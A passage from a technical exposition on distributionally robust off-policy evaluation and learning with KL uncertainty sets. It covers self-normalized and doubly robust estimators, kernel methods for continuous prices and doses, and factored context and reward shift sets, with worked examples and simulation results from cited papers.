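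Ordinary inverse propensity scoring has no comparable failure. On the pilot log, it gives 0.5 where the self-normalized form gives 0.6, an error proportional to the missing weight. An unmatched record contributes 0 whether the average is of rewards or of exp(−r/α). In an average of rewards, that 0 is the same as a customer who buys nothing, but in an average of exp(−r/α), it corresponds to an infinitely high reward. Si and colleagues noticed a symptom of this when they used the undivided version to choose policies, because the search favored policies that agreed with the log as rarely as possible.

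An average weight below exp(−δ) is fairly common. If a firm chooses between two actions by a fair coin, the undivided estimate is infinite for 18% of logs with 100 records at δ = 0.1, and for 16% of logs with 10,000 records at δ = 0.01. Si and colleagues prove that the difference between the two versions shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but only for logs above a minimum size. For the fair coin and a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, that minimum is about 11,000 records at δ = 0.1 and 1.1 million at δ = 0.01.

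The division makes the weights a probability distribution over the matching records, so the estimate must lie between the lowest matching reward and the weighted average reward, whatever the average weight was.

### How large the sampling error is

For large n, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true worst-case value with standard error σ/√n. Blanchet and colleagues prove this central limit theorem under the three assumptions from the first section, plus a condition that every possible reward has some minimum probability (or density) in every context. With e(Y) = exp(−Y/α) and α at its best value, the variance is

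σ² = ( α² / E₀[e(Y)]² ) · E₀[ ( e(Y) − E₀[e(Y)] )² / π0(π(X) | X) ]

The squared difference measures how much the tilted rewards vary from customer to customer. Dividing it by the propensity accounts for the unmatched records, since only a tenth of the records are usable for an action that the logging policy took one time in ten. The factor 1/E₀[e(Y)]² comes from the logarithm, which turns absolute errors into relative ones, and α² converts the result back into units of reward.

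The error in α has no separate term because the objective is flat at its peak, so a slightly wrong α changes the estimate only to second order.

A shorter form uses the ratio L* between the worst environment and P0:

σ² = α² · E₀[ (L* − 1)² / π0(π(X) | X) ]

For the coin flip at δ = 0.1, α is 1.06 and L* is 0.56 for a success and 1.44 for a failure, so (L* − 1)² is 0.193 in both cases. If the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability, 1/π0 is 2 and σ² = 1.123 × 0.193 × 2 = 0.434. With 10,000 records, the worst-case value of 0.280 has a standard error of 0.659/100 = 0.0066. The ordinary policy value of 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.0071 from the same log, so the worst-case estimate is no less precise here.

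Without the division, the standard error would be 0.0125, and at δ = 0.01 it would be 0.036 instead of 0.0070. The extra error is approximately α(w̄ − 1), and α becomes large when the radius is small. Si and colleagues also compare the two variances and conclude that dividing generally gives the smaller one. Their printed inequality points the other way, but the algebra supports their conclusion under their condition that the propensities are fairly uniform.

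If the best α is zero, the worst-case value is the lowest possible reward, and the error goes to zero faster than 1/√n. A later section turns standard errors into confidence limits.

### Weighting inside the exponential

Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, had already combined KL sets with logged decisions. Their formula looks almost the same, but the weight multiplies the reward inside the exponential. In terms of rewards instead of costs, and leaving out the cap they put on large weights, they maximize

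−α log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−wᵢ rᵢ/α) ) − αδ

As Blanchet and colleagues point out, this estimate does not converge to the worst-case value, however long the log is. It treats wᵢrᵢ as the outcome and computes how far the average of that product could fall if the distribution of log records changed. Each record includes the action the logging policy chose, so the uncertainty set includes changes in how the firm made its past offers. Those changes do not affect how customers in a new market will respond to the target policy.

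The formula can converge to a value far below the worst-case value. With two equally logged actions, the coin flip's weighted reward is 2 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. At δ = 0.1, the formula converges to 0.155, although the worst-case value is 0.280. With a propensity of 0.1, it converges to 0 because the weighted reward is zero in 95% of records. The policy that earns exactly 0.45 every time has a worst-case value of 0.45 at every radius, but the formula converges to 0.252 for it under equal logging.

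Faury and colleagues instead wanted a cautious estimate of the policy's value in the old environment, one that allows for the chance that a finite log is misleading. For that purpose, the randomness of the logging policy belongs in the set, and they let the set's radius shrink in proportion to 1/n. Their method did better than earlier ones on four benchmark datasets. If an analyst uses their formula with a fixed radius to represent a new market, the answer will depend on who was offered what in the old market.

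### Simulated checks

Si and colleagues tested both versions of their estimator on simulated data. Each context consisted of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, only two of which affected the rewards. There were four actions with normally distributed rewards, and the logging policy chose each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the context. The target policy was a fixed decision tree of depth three. No formula gave the true worst-case value, so they compared the estimates with a benchmark computed from the potential rewards of all four actions for each simulated context.

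At δ = 0.2, with 100 repetitions for each size of log, they report these averages and standard errors:

| | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | 0.0294 ± 0.0312 | 0.0258 ± 0.0101 | 0.0247 ± 0.0030 |
| With division | 0.0256 ± 0.0207 | 0.0255 ± 0.0066 | 0.0245 ± 0.0021 |
| All rewards visible | 0.0267 ± 0.0099 | 0.0254 ± 0.0034 | 0.0247 ± 0.0010 |

All three estimates approach the same number, and making the log 100 times longer cuts the standard error about tenfold, consistent with the theorem. Dividing by the average weight cuts the standard error by about a third at every log size. Seeing only one reward out of four roughly doubles the standard error compared with the benchmark. With 1,000 records, the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate.

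In a second test they varied the radius, using a single log of 100,000 records:

| δ | Without division | With division | All rewards visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2489 | 0.2470 | 0.2492 |
| 0.2 | 0.0243 | 0.0259 | 0.0253 |
| 0.4 | −0.0587 | −0.0576 | −0.0588 |
| 0.6 | −0.1207 | −0.1198 | −0.1215 |
| 0.8 | −0.1723 | −0.1716 | −0.1741 |

The divided version stays within 0.0025 of the benchmark at all five radii. The undivided version is closer at four of them, but one log is not enough to rank the two. The values can fall below zero because normally distributed rewards have no lower limit. For the same reason, the simulation does not meet the theorem's assumption of bounded rewards.

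These conditions are favorable because the propensities are known and never fall below 0.2. The tests check only the estimate, not whether the radius suits any real market.

### Where the estimator breaks

Small propensities are the most obvious cause of imprecise estimates. In the storage firm's original log of 1,000 customers, only one in ten received the cloud offer. The target policy's worst-case value at δ = 0.1 is 0.235, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.034. About 91% of the variance comes from younger customers, only about 50 of whom have a matching record, so collecting more records of older customers would barely reduce the standard error.

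When few records match, the estimate also tends to be too high, which is the wrong direction for a lower bound. If we split a log into two halves with equal total weight and find the worst environment for each, a mixture of the two environments lies within the radius of the whole log. The whole log's estimate therefore cannot exceed the average of the two halves' estimates, so shorter logs give higher bounds on average. The benchmark in the first simulation fits this pattern, falling from 0.0267 to 0.0247 as the log grows. The pilot log's estimate of 0.378 is well above the true 0.235, but its standard error is about 0.26 with eight records, so chance could explain the gap.

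In extreme cases the estimate stops changing with the radius. If every matching customer bought something, the estimate is 1 at any δ, because the estimator can only reweight outcomes in the log. Kallus and colleagues show that the earlier rule for when α is zero also applies to the log, with shares of the total weight in place of probabilities. A single heavily weighted record can then fix the estimate at its own reward. If record 1 in the pilot log had the lowest reward of the three matching records, its 60% share of the weight would make the estimate equal to that reward at any radius above 0.51.

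A worst case that depends on rare low rewards is harder to notice, because the propensities can be good. The earlier policy that earns 1 except for one failure in a thousand has a worst-case value of 0.963 at δ = 0.1. If the log contains two actions, chosen equally often, about 500 of 1,000 records match the policy, and there is a 61% chance that none of them is a failure, which makes the estimate exactly 1. A single failure among 500 matching records lowers it to 0.954. With 10,000 records, the estimate's standard error is 0.0045, ten times that of the ordinary policy value, because the tilt multiplies the weight of each failure by 37.

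The central limit theorem still holds for this policy, but the normal approximation is useless until the log contains a fair number of failures. The same difficulty appears in problems with many steps. The error analysis in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* applies when even the rarest transition between states appears in the data at no less than three quarters of its true frequency. As a simple check before trusting the estimate, an analyst can count the matching records with low rewards.

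When the action is a price on a continuous scale, the charged price almost never exactly matches the target policy's price. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that weights each record by how close the two prices are, and again divides by the total weight. A wider window around the target policy's price includes more records but blurs the difference between prices.

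None of these versions uses the rewards in unmatched records, but a model fitted to those rewards could help predict how similar customers would respond. Kallus and colleagues prove that the self-normalized estimator therefore has a variance above the lowest achievable when the log is long, even if the propensities are known. Their own estimator reaches that minimum by adding a reward model, which also helps when the firm never recorded its propensities.

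## Estimation when the logging policy is unknown

Many logs contain no propensities. A hospital, for example, records which treatment each patient received, but not how likely the doctor was to choose it. The analyst must estimate the propensities with a model that predicts the action from the context, and errors in that model directly affect the weighted estimator.

Suppose the storage firm has lost the rule it used to choose its American offers. It uses a propensity model to estimate that younger customers got the cloud offer with probability 0.05, when the true probability was 0.1. The estimates for older customers are correct. Matching records of younger customers now get a weight of 20 instead of 10. Dividing by the total weight doesn't correct this, because it only removes errors that inflate every weight by the same factor. Younger customers therefore make up two thirds of the weighted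 log, which raises the target policy's estimated purchase rate from 0.45 to 0.5 and its estimated worst-case value at δ = 0.1 from 0.235 to 0.280.

A longer log improves the estimate only as fast as it improves the propensity model. Wang, Kallus and colleagues, in *Doubly Robust Distributional Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call the effect of propensity error first-order, meaning that halving this error roughly halves the resulting error in the estimate. Flexible machine-learning models often learn slowly. If the propensity error shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the log length, a log 100 times as long cuts it by a factor of about 3.2 and sampling error by a factor of 10, so in long logs the propensity error is the larger of the two.

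### Why one reward model is not enough

For an ordinary policy value, the doubly robust estimator deals with this problem by adding a model of the mean reward. The worst-case value depends instead on the average of exp(−Y/α), so the model would have to predict

f₀(x, a; α) = E₀[ exp(−R(a)/α) | X = x ]

The mean reward does not determine the average of exp(−R/α). A customer who always spends 0.5 and one who spends 0 or 1 with equal chance have the same mean, but at α = 1 this average is 0.61 for the first and 0.68 for the second. The function also changes with α, and the best α is unknown until the end of the calculation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best α could be anywhere between 0 and 1/δ, which seems to require infinitely many regressions.

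Rewards that are always 0 or 1 are an exception. In that case exp(−R/α) equals 1 − R(1 − exp(−1/α)), so a single model of the probability that R = 1, such as a purchase probability, gives f₀ at every α. The difficulty remains for order values, revenues and health scores.

Kallus and colleagues avoid it by making a first guess of α and fitting regressions only there. They call this localization.

### The localized estimator

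Write W₀(α) for the average of exp(−Y/α) under P0 and W₁(α) for the average of Y exp(−Y/α). At the peak of the dual objective the slope is zero, so the best α satisfies

−log W₀(α) − W₁(α)/(α W₀(α)) − δ = 0

and the worst-case value is −α log W₀(α) − αδ. These are the moment equations, and they contain only two unknown averages. The procedure estimates them as follows:

1. Split the log at random into K parts.
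2. Set one part aside and fit a propensity model to the rest.
3. Divide the rest into two halves. Use the first half to get a guess of α, for example from the weighted estimator. Use the second half to fit two regressions at that guess: f̂₀, which predicts exp(−r/α), and f̂₁, which predicts r exp(−r/α).
4. For each record in the part set aside, and for j = 0 and 1, compute Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) f̂ⱼ(xᵢ, a) + ŵᵢ( rᵢʲ exp(−rᵢ/α) − f̂ⱼ(xᵢ, aᵢ) ), where ŵᵢ is the estimated weight.
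5. Repeat for every part, average over the whole log to get Ŵ₀(α) and Ŵ₁(α), and find the α that solves the slope equation. Substitute it to get the worst-case value.

The final search varies α only inside exp(−rᵢ/α) and leaves the regressions fixed at the guessed value of α. Kallus and colleagues start Newton's method from the average of the K guesses.

The regressions don't have to be right if the propensities are correct. For example, suppose the guess is α = 1 and the firm's model gives younger customers a 50% chance of buying cloud storage when the true chance is 60%. Its prediction f̂₀ is then 0.684. Among younger customers, the 90% who got the flash drive offer each contribute 0.684 to the average. The 6% who got the cloud offer and bought each contribute 0.684 + 10 × (0.368 − 0.684) = −2.48, and the 4% who got it and didn't buy each contribute 3.84. The average is 0.621, the correct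 value for a purchase rate of 60%.

When the weights are correct, the residuals remove any error in the prediction, including the error from fitting the regression at a slightly wrong α. A rough guess of α is therefore good enough.

Splitting the log in this way, called cross-fitting, ensures that no record is compared with a prediction from a model fitted to that record. A flexible model partly memorizes its training data, so its residuals there are too small to correct its errors. Two parts are enough for the theory, and Kallus and colleagues consider five a reasonable choice in practice. With five parts, though, each regression uses only 40% of the log.

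### What Neyman orthogonality buys

The equations in step 4 are Neyman orthogonal, which means that the derivative of their average with respect to either model is zero when both models are correct. A small error in one model therefore has little effect on the estimate.

The proof that Kallus and colleagues give for their policy-learning method shows that an error in either the reward regression or the propensities averages out when the other is right. The calculation above showed this for an error in the regression. An error in the propensities averages out because, when the regression is right, it multiplies only the part of the reward that cannot be predicted from the context, which has mean zero. When both models are wrong, the product of their errors remains, as with the ordinary doubly robust estimator.

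For the localized estimator, this product must shrink faster than sampling error:

(propensity error) × (regression error + error in the guess of α) = o(n^(−1/2))

The errors of the two models are root-mean-square averages. A guess from the weighted estimator has an error of at most the same order as the propensity error, so it is enough for the propensity error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) and the regression error to shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/4). With 10,000 records, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01, so two fairly rough models can together produce an error no larger than the sampling noise.

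Under this condition and the earlier assumptions, Kallus and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal around the true worst-case value, with the same standard error as if both models were known exactly. As noted earlier, no regular estimator does better in long logs, a property called efficiency. For a target policy that takes one fixed action in each context, their result gives the variance

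σ² = (α²/W₀²) · ( E₀[ Var(e(Y) | X) / π0(π(X) | X) ] + Var₀( f₀(X, π(X); α) ) )

where e(Y) = exp(−Y/α) as before. The weighted estimator divides all the variation in e(Y) by the propensity. Here the division applies only to the variation that the context leaves unexplained, so the gain depends on how well the context predicts the reward.

For the storage firm's log of 1,000 customers, the standard error falls only from 0.034 to 0.032, because age is a weak predictor of who buys. The gain is larger for a policy under which every younger customer buys and no older customer does. With 10,000 records and two actions logged equally often, its standard error falls from 0.0066 to 0.0047. If every customer buys with probability 50%, the standard error stays at 0.0066.

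### How far the double protection goes

Like the ordinary doubly robust estimator, the localized one still works when the reward model is wrong, as long as the propensities are correct. But if only the regressions are correct, a single run leaves some error.

With an unlimited log, the firm that put the cloud propensity at 0.05 instead of 0.1 gets a worst-case value of 0.280 and α = 1.06 from the weighted estimator. The correct values are 0.235 and 1.02. With perfect regressions at α = 1.06, the localized estimator gives 0.237. A small error remains because the final search moves α away from 1.06, and the wrong weights multiply the resulting change in exp(−r/α). A second run that starts from the new α gives 0.236, and further runs come closer to 0.235. Kallus and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure in this way when the first guess is poor, though this takes more computation.

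If one model's error never shrinks, the product of the two errors shrinks only as fast as the other model's error, so a slow learner makes the whole estimate converge slowly. In the abstract of *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (2026) states that one consistent model is enough for the usual n^(−1/2) rate, even if it learns slowly. But the theorem requires the two errors to shrink like n^(−β) and n^(−γ) with β + γ ≥ 1/2.

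When both models are poor, combining them can be worse than using either alone. Suppose the firm estimates the cloud propensity for younger customers at 0.02 instead of 0.1 and their purchase rate at 40% instead of 60%, with no errors for older customers. At δ = 0.1, an unlimited log gives these results (with the regressions fitted at the final α):

| Method | Estimated worst-case value |
|---|---|
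| Reward model alone | 0.151 |
| Weighted estimator | 0.328 |
| Doubly robust, weights as estimated | 0.671 |
| Doubly robust, weights divided by their average | 0.296 |
| True value | 0.235 |

The weights are five times too large, so they inflate the correction to the reward model from 0.2 to 1.0, and the estimated purchase rate of younger customers becomes 140%. An estimate that is too high is especially harmful here because the firm wants a lower bound. Dividing by the average weight reduces the error, and Kallus and colleagues did this in their simulations because it helped in small logs.

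Such accidents are more likely when propensities are small. In the proof for policy learning, the bound on the product of errors contains the factor 1/η², which is 100 when the smallest propensity, η, is 0.1. The average estimated weight should be close to 1, so the value of 3 in this example is a warning sign. An analyst can also compare the estimates from the reward model, the weighted estimator and the doubly robust estimator. A large disagreement means that the reward model, the propensity model or both are wrong, although agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

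### Simulations with known and estimated propensities

Kallus and colleagues compared their estimator with the weighted one on simulated contexts spread evenly over a square. The five actions had directions 72 degrees apart, and each gave its highest rewards for contexts in its own direction. Rewards were normally distributed, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5 depending on the action. The logging policy favored the better actions more strongly than the target policy did. In the corners of the square, it chose its least likely action about 0.3% of the time, and the weights reached about 11.

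The experiments used radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, five-fold cross-fitting and 30 repetitions. Both estimators received the true propensities in one version and estimates from gradient-boosted trees in the other. Trees also fitted the reward regressions in both versions.

Once the log was long enough, the doubly robust estimator had the lower mean squared error in every setting, and its error fell faster as the log grew. Wang and colleagues report that it reduced mean squared error by up to a factor of ten, which makes a typical error up to about three times smaller. With 10,000 or more records, the doubly robust estimator with estimated propensities was competitive with methods that used the true propensities.

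The exception was a small log with unknown propensities and a large radius, where the doubly robust estimator could be less stable than the weighted one. A likely reason is that a large radius makes α small, so exp(−r/α) depends heavily on a few low rewards, and the regression is fitted to a fraction of a small log, which contains hardly any of them. The test is also easy for the propensity model, which has to learn a smooth rule in two dimensions. A hospital with fifty patient characteristics may need far more than 10,000 records.

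The method carries over to other divergences, with three regressions for a general f-divergence and two for the Cressie–Read family with k > 1.

### Prices and doses

Leung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data*, analyze the version of the weighted estimator that counts records with nearby prices or doses. Its weights are

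wᵢ = K( (π(xᵢ) − aᵢ)/h ) / ( h · π0(aᵢ | xᵢ) )

Here K is a kernel, typically a bell-shaped curve, the bandwidth h sets its width, and π0 is now a probability density.

Smoothing adds a bias, because customers who saw a slightly different price respond slightly differently. If the response changes linearly with price, the errors from higher and lower prices cancel, so the bias comes only from curvature and is proportional to h², where h is the bandwidth. The standard error is proportional to 1/√(nh), so it grows as the bandwidth shrinks. A bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/5) balances the two best and gives a total error of order n^(−2/5). Making the log 100 times as long then reduces the error about sixfold instead of tenfold.

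An analyst could instead sort the actions into a few bins and use the method for discrete actions. Leung and colleagues compared binning with the kernel method in a simulation. The outcome was 5 + x/a plus noise, the logged action a lay between x and x + 1, and the candidate policies were a = βx with β between 1 and 3. The best possible worst-case value at δ = 0.05 was 6.41. Over 100 datasets with 2,500 training and 2,500 test records each, the kernel method averaged 6.24, while binning averaged 5.88 with two bins, 5.85 with three and 5.83 with four.

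These numbers reflect both the quality of the chosen policy and the error of the evaluation, because Leung and colleagues evaluated each policy with the same method that had chosen it. The best policy, β = 1, also takes the lowest action that the logging policy took. The kernel has data on only one side of that action, so its errors cannot cancel, which probably explains part of the gap between 6.24 and 6.41.

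A second simulation compared a policy chosen for its worst-case value at δ = 0.2 with one chosen for its ordinary value, testing both on the worst of 100 perturbed datasets. With 2,500 training records, the first policy earned 5.46 and the second 5.00. With 500 records, they earned almost the same (4.94 and 4.95).

They also used the records of 3,306 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors must adjust for each patient, but simulated the outcomes. They chose policies using data from patients under 70 and tested them on older ones. The ordinary policy averaged 6.377, and the best of the worst-case policies, with δ = 0.4, averaged 6.454. The standard errors were about 0.045, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

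Errors in an estimated π0 directly affect the kernel method, as they do the weighted estimator for discrete actions. Xu and colleagues combine the kernel with localization to estimate the worst-case revenue of a pricing policy. For each record, they take the regression's prediction at the target policy's price and add the kernel-weighted residual at the price the customer saw. This again requires one propensity model and two regressions for each part of the log.

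Their estimator has an error of order 1/√(nh) and reaches the efficiency limit for this problem. Because this error is larger than 1/√n, the models' errors can shrink more slowly. With h proportional to n^(−1/5), the exponents of the propensity error and of the slower of the other two errors need to add up to only 0.4 rather than 0.5. However, the condition applies to each model's largest error over all contexts and prices, which is stricter than a condition on the average error.

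Revenue poses a further difficulty because it is not smooth in the price. The revenue from a customer rises with the price up to the customer's limit, then drops to zero. Xu and colleagues assume that the unpredictable part of customers' limits has a smooth distribution, which makes average revenue smooth in the price. They also undersmooth, choosing a bandwidth slightly smaller than the one that minimizes total error. This makes the bias negligible next to the standard error, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid. Since each customer pays either the listed price or nothing, one model of the purchase probability could in principle replace both regressions and give their values at every α.

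In simulations with three context variables, radii of 0.1 to 0.3 and 20 repetitions, the doubly robust estimator had a lower mean squared error than the kernel-weighted one in long logs, but it could be less stable with fewer than 1,000 records. Xu and colleagues clip the logged prices to between 0.5 and 3, which puts about half of them at one of the limits, but both methods estimate π0 as a normal density. The doubly robust estimator's advantage in long logs may therefore come partly from its regressions compensating for the wrong propensity model.

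Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the chosen pricing policy's worst-case value and the best achievable one shrinks at a rate of n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors, when the distribution is smooth enough. Leung and colleagues had proved a rate of n^(−1/4). The improvement comes more from the proof than from the regressions, since the new bound also covers the kernel-weighted method.

Xu and colleagues also used 500 hotel listings from the travel site Expedia to choose pricing policies, which they tested on data reweighted to be unfavorable. The doubly robust worst-case policy scored 6.350, the kernel-weighted one 6.254 and an ordinary policy 6.201. These differences are too small to establish a ranking, because the standard errors were between 0.6 and 0.9. The scores also come from a linear reward model fitted to the training data, so an error in that model could change the order.

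## Separating changes in contexts from changes in rewards

The estimators so far all target the lowest value within a single radius δ of the joint distribution. That radius limits the total change in the environment but not how it divides between contexts and rewards. An analyst who expects only one of the two to change can use a smaller set. The KL divergence makes this convenient because it splits exactly into two parts:

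D(P ‖ P0) = D(P_X ‖ P0_X) + E_{P_X}[ D(P_{R|X} ‖ P0_{R|X}) ]

Here P_X is the distribution of contexts and P_{R|X} is the distribution of rewards given the context. This identity is the chain rule for KL divergence. It holds because the joint probability of a context and its rewards is the probability of the context times the probability of the rewards given the context, so the log ratio of new to old probabilities is the sum of a log ratio for the context and one for the rewards. The last term averages over contexts in the new environment, so even a large change in the rewards of a group that is rare there uses little of the radius.

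At a joint radius of 0.1, the worst environment for the storage firm's target policy has a smaller share of younger customers, which accounts for only 0.009 of the radius, and lower purchase rates, which account for the other 0.091. Ruling out a change in the age mix would hardly raise the bound for this policy.

For other policies the distinction matters much more. Consider again the two policies that both earn 1 half the time. Under the age-split policy, every younger customer buys and no older customer does. Under the coin-flip policy, every customer buys with probability 50%. At a radius of 0.1 their worst-case values are:

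| What may change | Age-split policy | Coin-flip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts and rewards jointly | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Contexts only | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Rewards only | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The age-split policy withstands changes in rewards only because no younger customer refused the offer under P0. As with the American partner's commission, the set therefore contains no environment where a younger customer refuses it.

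### A worst case in two layers

In *Factored DRO*, Mu, Chandak and colleagues use two radii, δ_x for contexts and δ_r for rewards. Their motivating example is a campaign to raise voter turnout, where both the makeup of a city's population and the effect of a mailed letter on a given kind of voter may change.

The inner layer takes each context x and action a separately and finds the lowest average reward within δ_r of the old reward distribution:

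Q(x, a) = max over α > 0 of { −α log E₀[ exp(−R/α) | x, a ] − αδ_r }

The outer layer treats these values as the rewards and finds the least favorable mix of contexts within δ_x:

V(π) = max over α > 0 of { −α log E₀[ exp(−Q(X, π)/α) ] − αδ_x }

Here Q(x, π) is the average of Q(x, a) over the target policy's actions in context x. Both formulas come from Hu and Hong's dual, applied first to each context-action pair and then to the contexts.

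For the storage firm with δ_r = 0.1, the inner layer lowers the cloud purchase rate of younger customers from 60% to 38% and the flash drive purchase rate of older customers from 30% to 11%. With δ_x = 0.1, the outer layer lowers the share of younger customers from 50% to 28%. The different sets compare as follows:

| Set | Younger share | Younger buying cloud | Older buying flash | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
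| Joint, radius 0.1 | 43% | 36% | 14% | 0.235 |
| Contexts only, 0.1 | 28% | 60% | 30% | 0.384 |
| Rewards only, 0.1 | 50% | 38% | 11% | 0.245 |
| Factored, 0.1 each | 28% | 38% | 11% | 0.187 |

The inner values do not depend on the target policy, so the firm can calculate them once and reuse them for every policy it considers. This also makes policies easier to compare. If only rewards may change, a single market is the worst one for every policy, namely the market where each offer does as badly as the radius allows in each age group. Offering everyone a flash drive would earn 0.079 in that market and the target policy would earn 0.245. With a joint set, by contrast, each policy has its own worst market. (Once δ_x is positive, the worst mix of contexts again depends on the policy.)

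To estimate Q(x, a), Mu and colleagues average exp(−r/α) over the logged records with that context and action. Their printed formula divides by the expected number of such records instead of the actual number, so the weights again do not average one. If a combination has 1% fewer records than expected, a reward radius of 0.001 effectively becomes −0.009, and the objective has no maximum. Dividing by the actual number avoids this problem.

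The error in the estimated value provably shrinks at a rate of √(log n / n), where n is the length of the log. The proof assumes that the best α of the inner layer is above zero and that there are finitely many contexts, each with some minimum probability. The result also holds only for long logs. With 50 equally common contexts and two actions logged equally often, a guarantee with 95% probability needs about 166,000 records, or some 1,660 for each context-action pair. The error bound contains the factor 1/δ_r², which is a million at the radius of 0.001 used in most of the experiments, so the bound is of no practical help there.

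When contexts are continuous, each one may appear only once in the log. Sorting them into bins is possible, but coarse bins make the bound needlessly low and fine bins leave too few records in each. Mu and colleagues instead use a Taylor series:

E₀[ exp(−R/α) | x, a ] ≈ 1 + Σⱼ E₀[ (−R)ʲ | x, a ] / (j! αʲ)

They stop at j = 5 and fit one regression model that predicts all five powers of the reward. Since α does not enter the regressions, the same model works at every α. They found that models fitted directly to exp(−r/α) were unstable when α was small.

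The series is also inaccurate when α is small. For a reward of 1 and α = 1, it gives 0.367, close to the correct 0.368. At α = 0.34, the best α for the coin flip at a radius of 0.5, it gives −0.57 instead of 0.05. The method is therefore safest with small reward radii, for which the best α is large. When rewards are 0 or 1, the series is again unnecessary because a single model of the success probability is enough.

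### Whether a factored set is less conservative

Mu and colleagues argue that joint sets can be too conservative and that separate radii reduce the problem. Whether this is true depends on how one matches the radii.

Suppose there are two equally common contexts, and a policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. The worst-case values are:

| Set | Worst-case value |
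|---|---|
| Factored, 0.05 each | 0.284 |
| Joint, 0.1 | 0.280 |
| Factored, 0.1 each | 0.203 |
| Joint, 0.2 | 0.195 |

Replacing a joint radius of 0.1 with separate radii of 0.1 for contexts and rewards gives a much lower bound, because it doubles the total permitted change. If the two radii add up to the joint radius, the factored bound is higher than the joint bound, but only slightly. For a policy that takes one fixed action in each context, the factored bound can never be lower than the joint bound with the same total. By the chain rule, a change of at most δ_x in the contexts and at most δ_r in the rewards of every context is a total change of at most δ_x + δ_r, so the joint set of that radius contains every such change.

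A factored set can be less severe than a joint set even when each of its two radii equals the joint radius. Suppose a policy earns exactly 0.5 from 90% of customers and either 0 or 1, with equal probability, from the other 10%. Its worst-case value is 0.426 for a joint set with radius 0.1 but 0.444 for a factored set with both radii at 0.1. The joint set allows the change to be concentrated on the small group, where the chance of earning 1 falls from 50% to about 7%. The factored set limits the change within each group, so that chance falls only to 28%.

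A small-radius approximation explains these results. Let m(x) be the policy's average reward in context x and s(x) the standard deviation of its reward there. Applying Lam's formula to each layer gives the amount by which the bound falls below the ordinary policy value:

factored loss ≈ √(2δ_x) · SD(m(X)) + √(2δ_r) · E₀[s(X)]

joint loss ≈ √( 2δ · ( Var(m(X)) + E₀[s(X)²] ) )

In the example with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the standard deviation of m(X) is 0.3 and s(x) is 0.4 in both contexts. If each factored radius is δ/2, the factored loss is 0.700√δ and the joint loss is 0.707√δ, so the two bounds are close. The factored loss is much smaller when the analyst can set a small radius for the part that causes most of the variation. For example, with δ_x = 0.1 and δ_r = 0.001, the policy's worst-case value is about 0.35.

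A factored set helps mainly when the analyst knows which part of the environment will be stable. An analyst who doesn't know this may set both radii high to be safe and get a more pessimistic bound than a joint set would have given. Mu and colleagues recommend their method for guaranteeing protection against a particular amount of each kind of change. They also note that the worst case in a joint set can use the whole radius on changes in rewards, which leaves the policy unprotected against a change in contexts.

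### Experiments with Factored DRO

Mu and colleagues used the method to choose policies in three settings and compared it with the ordinary importance-weighted method, a variance-penalized version of it called POEM, and the joint KL method of Si and colleagues.

One simulation had 20,000 training records, four actions and four groups of customers. The actions' average rewards were 0.35, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.14 in two of the groups, and 0.35, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.14 in the other two. The policies were too simple to treat the two kinds of group completely differently. In the training data, 80% of the records came from groups where the third action was best, so always choosing it gave an average reward of 0.44. If the shares reversed, that average would fall to 0.26, while always choosing the first action would give 0.35 for any mix of the groups. The third action does worse than the first once its favorable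 groups make up less than half of the population, and an even mix has a divergence of 0.22 from the training mix. The first action is therefore better in the worst case when the context radius is above 0.22.

Factored DRO did worse than the ordinary method when the test population resembled the training population, but much better as the two populations became more different. Mu and colleagues put Factored DRO at a disadvantage by keeping its context radius fixed while choosing the best settings of POEM and the joint method for each test population.

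The other two settings used real data:

- Scene, an image classification dataset, supplied about 1,600 training records and 800 test records. Choosing the correct label brought a reward. One group of images made up 70% of the training data but only 15% of the test data, a divergence of 0.65, and the policy could not see which group an image belonged to.
- A randomized experiment on voter turnout in Michigan supplied about 44,000 training records from one city and 12,000 test records from others. The actions were four kinds of letter or no letter. Voting brought a reward of 1, and Mu and colleagues subtracted 0.09 for each letter to represent its cost. They deliberately chose cities with very different populations.

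Averaged over 30 runs, Factored DRO outperformed all three alternatives in both settings. The joint method did little better than the ordinary one when rewards were 0 or 1, and a later section explains why. In another simulation, with normally distributed rewards, the joint method also learned good policies, but Factored DRO did somewhat better on the training population at the same test performance. Both methods performed well when only the rewards changed.

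The main tests favor Factored DRO because they involve mostly context shift, and Mu and colleagues used that fact to set the reward radius to 0.001. The tests show how much knowing the source of a shift can help. In a real application, the analyst might be wrong about the source.

### When only the rewards may change

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, apply the worst case only to rewards. They argue that an analyst can often observe the contexts in the new environment and correct for any difference, but can't observe the new rewards before using the policy. To compute the worst-case value, they find the lowest mean reward in each context under any reward distribution within δ of the old one, then average these over the old contexts.

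Each context then has its own best α. For the storage firm at δ = 0.1, the best α is 1.11 for younger customers and 0.82 for older ones, whereas the joint set had a single α of 1.02. With many contexts, α becomes a function α(x) that the analyst must estimate.

The usual dual is awkward for this purpose because it takes the logarithm of an average within each context, and most contexts may occur only once. Wang and colleagues avoid the logarithm by adding another function, η(x). Writing Y for the reward the target policy earns, they maximize

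E₀[ −α(X) · exp( −(Y + η(X))/α(X) − 1 ) − η(X) − α(X)δ ]

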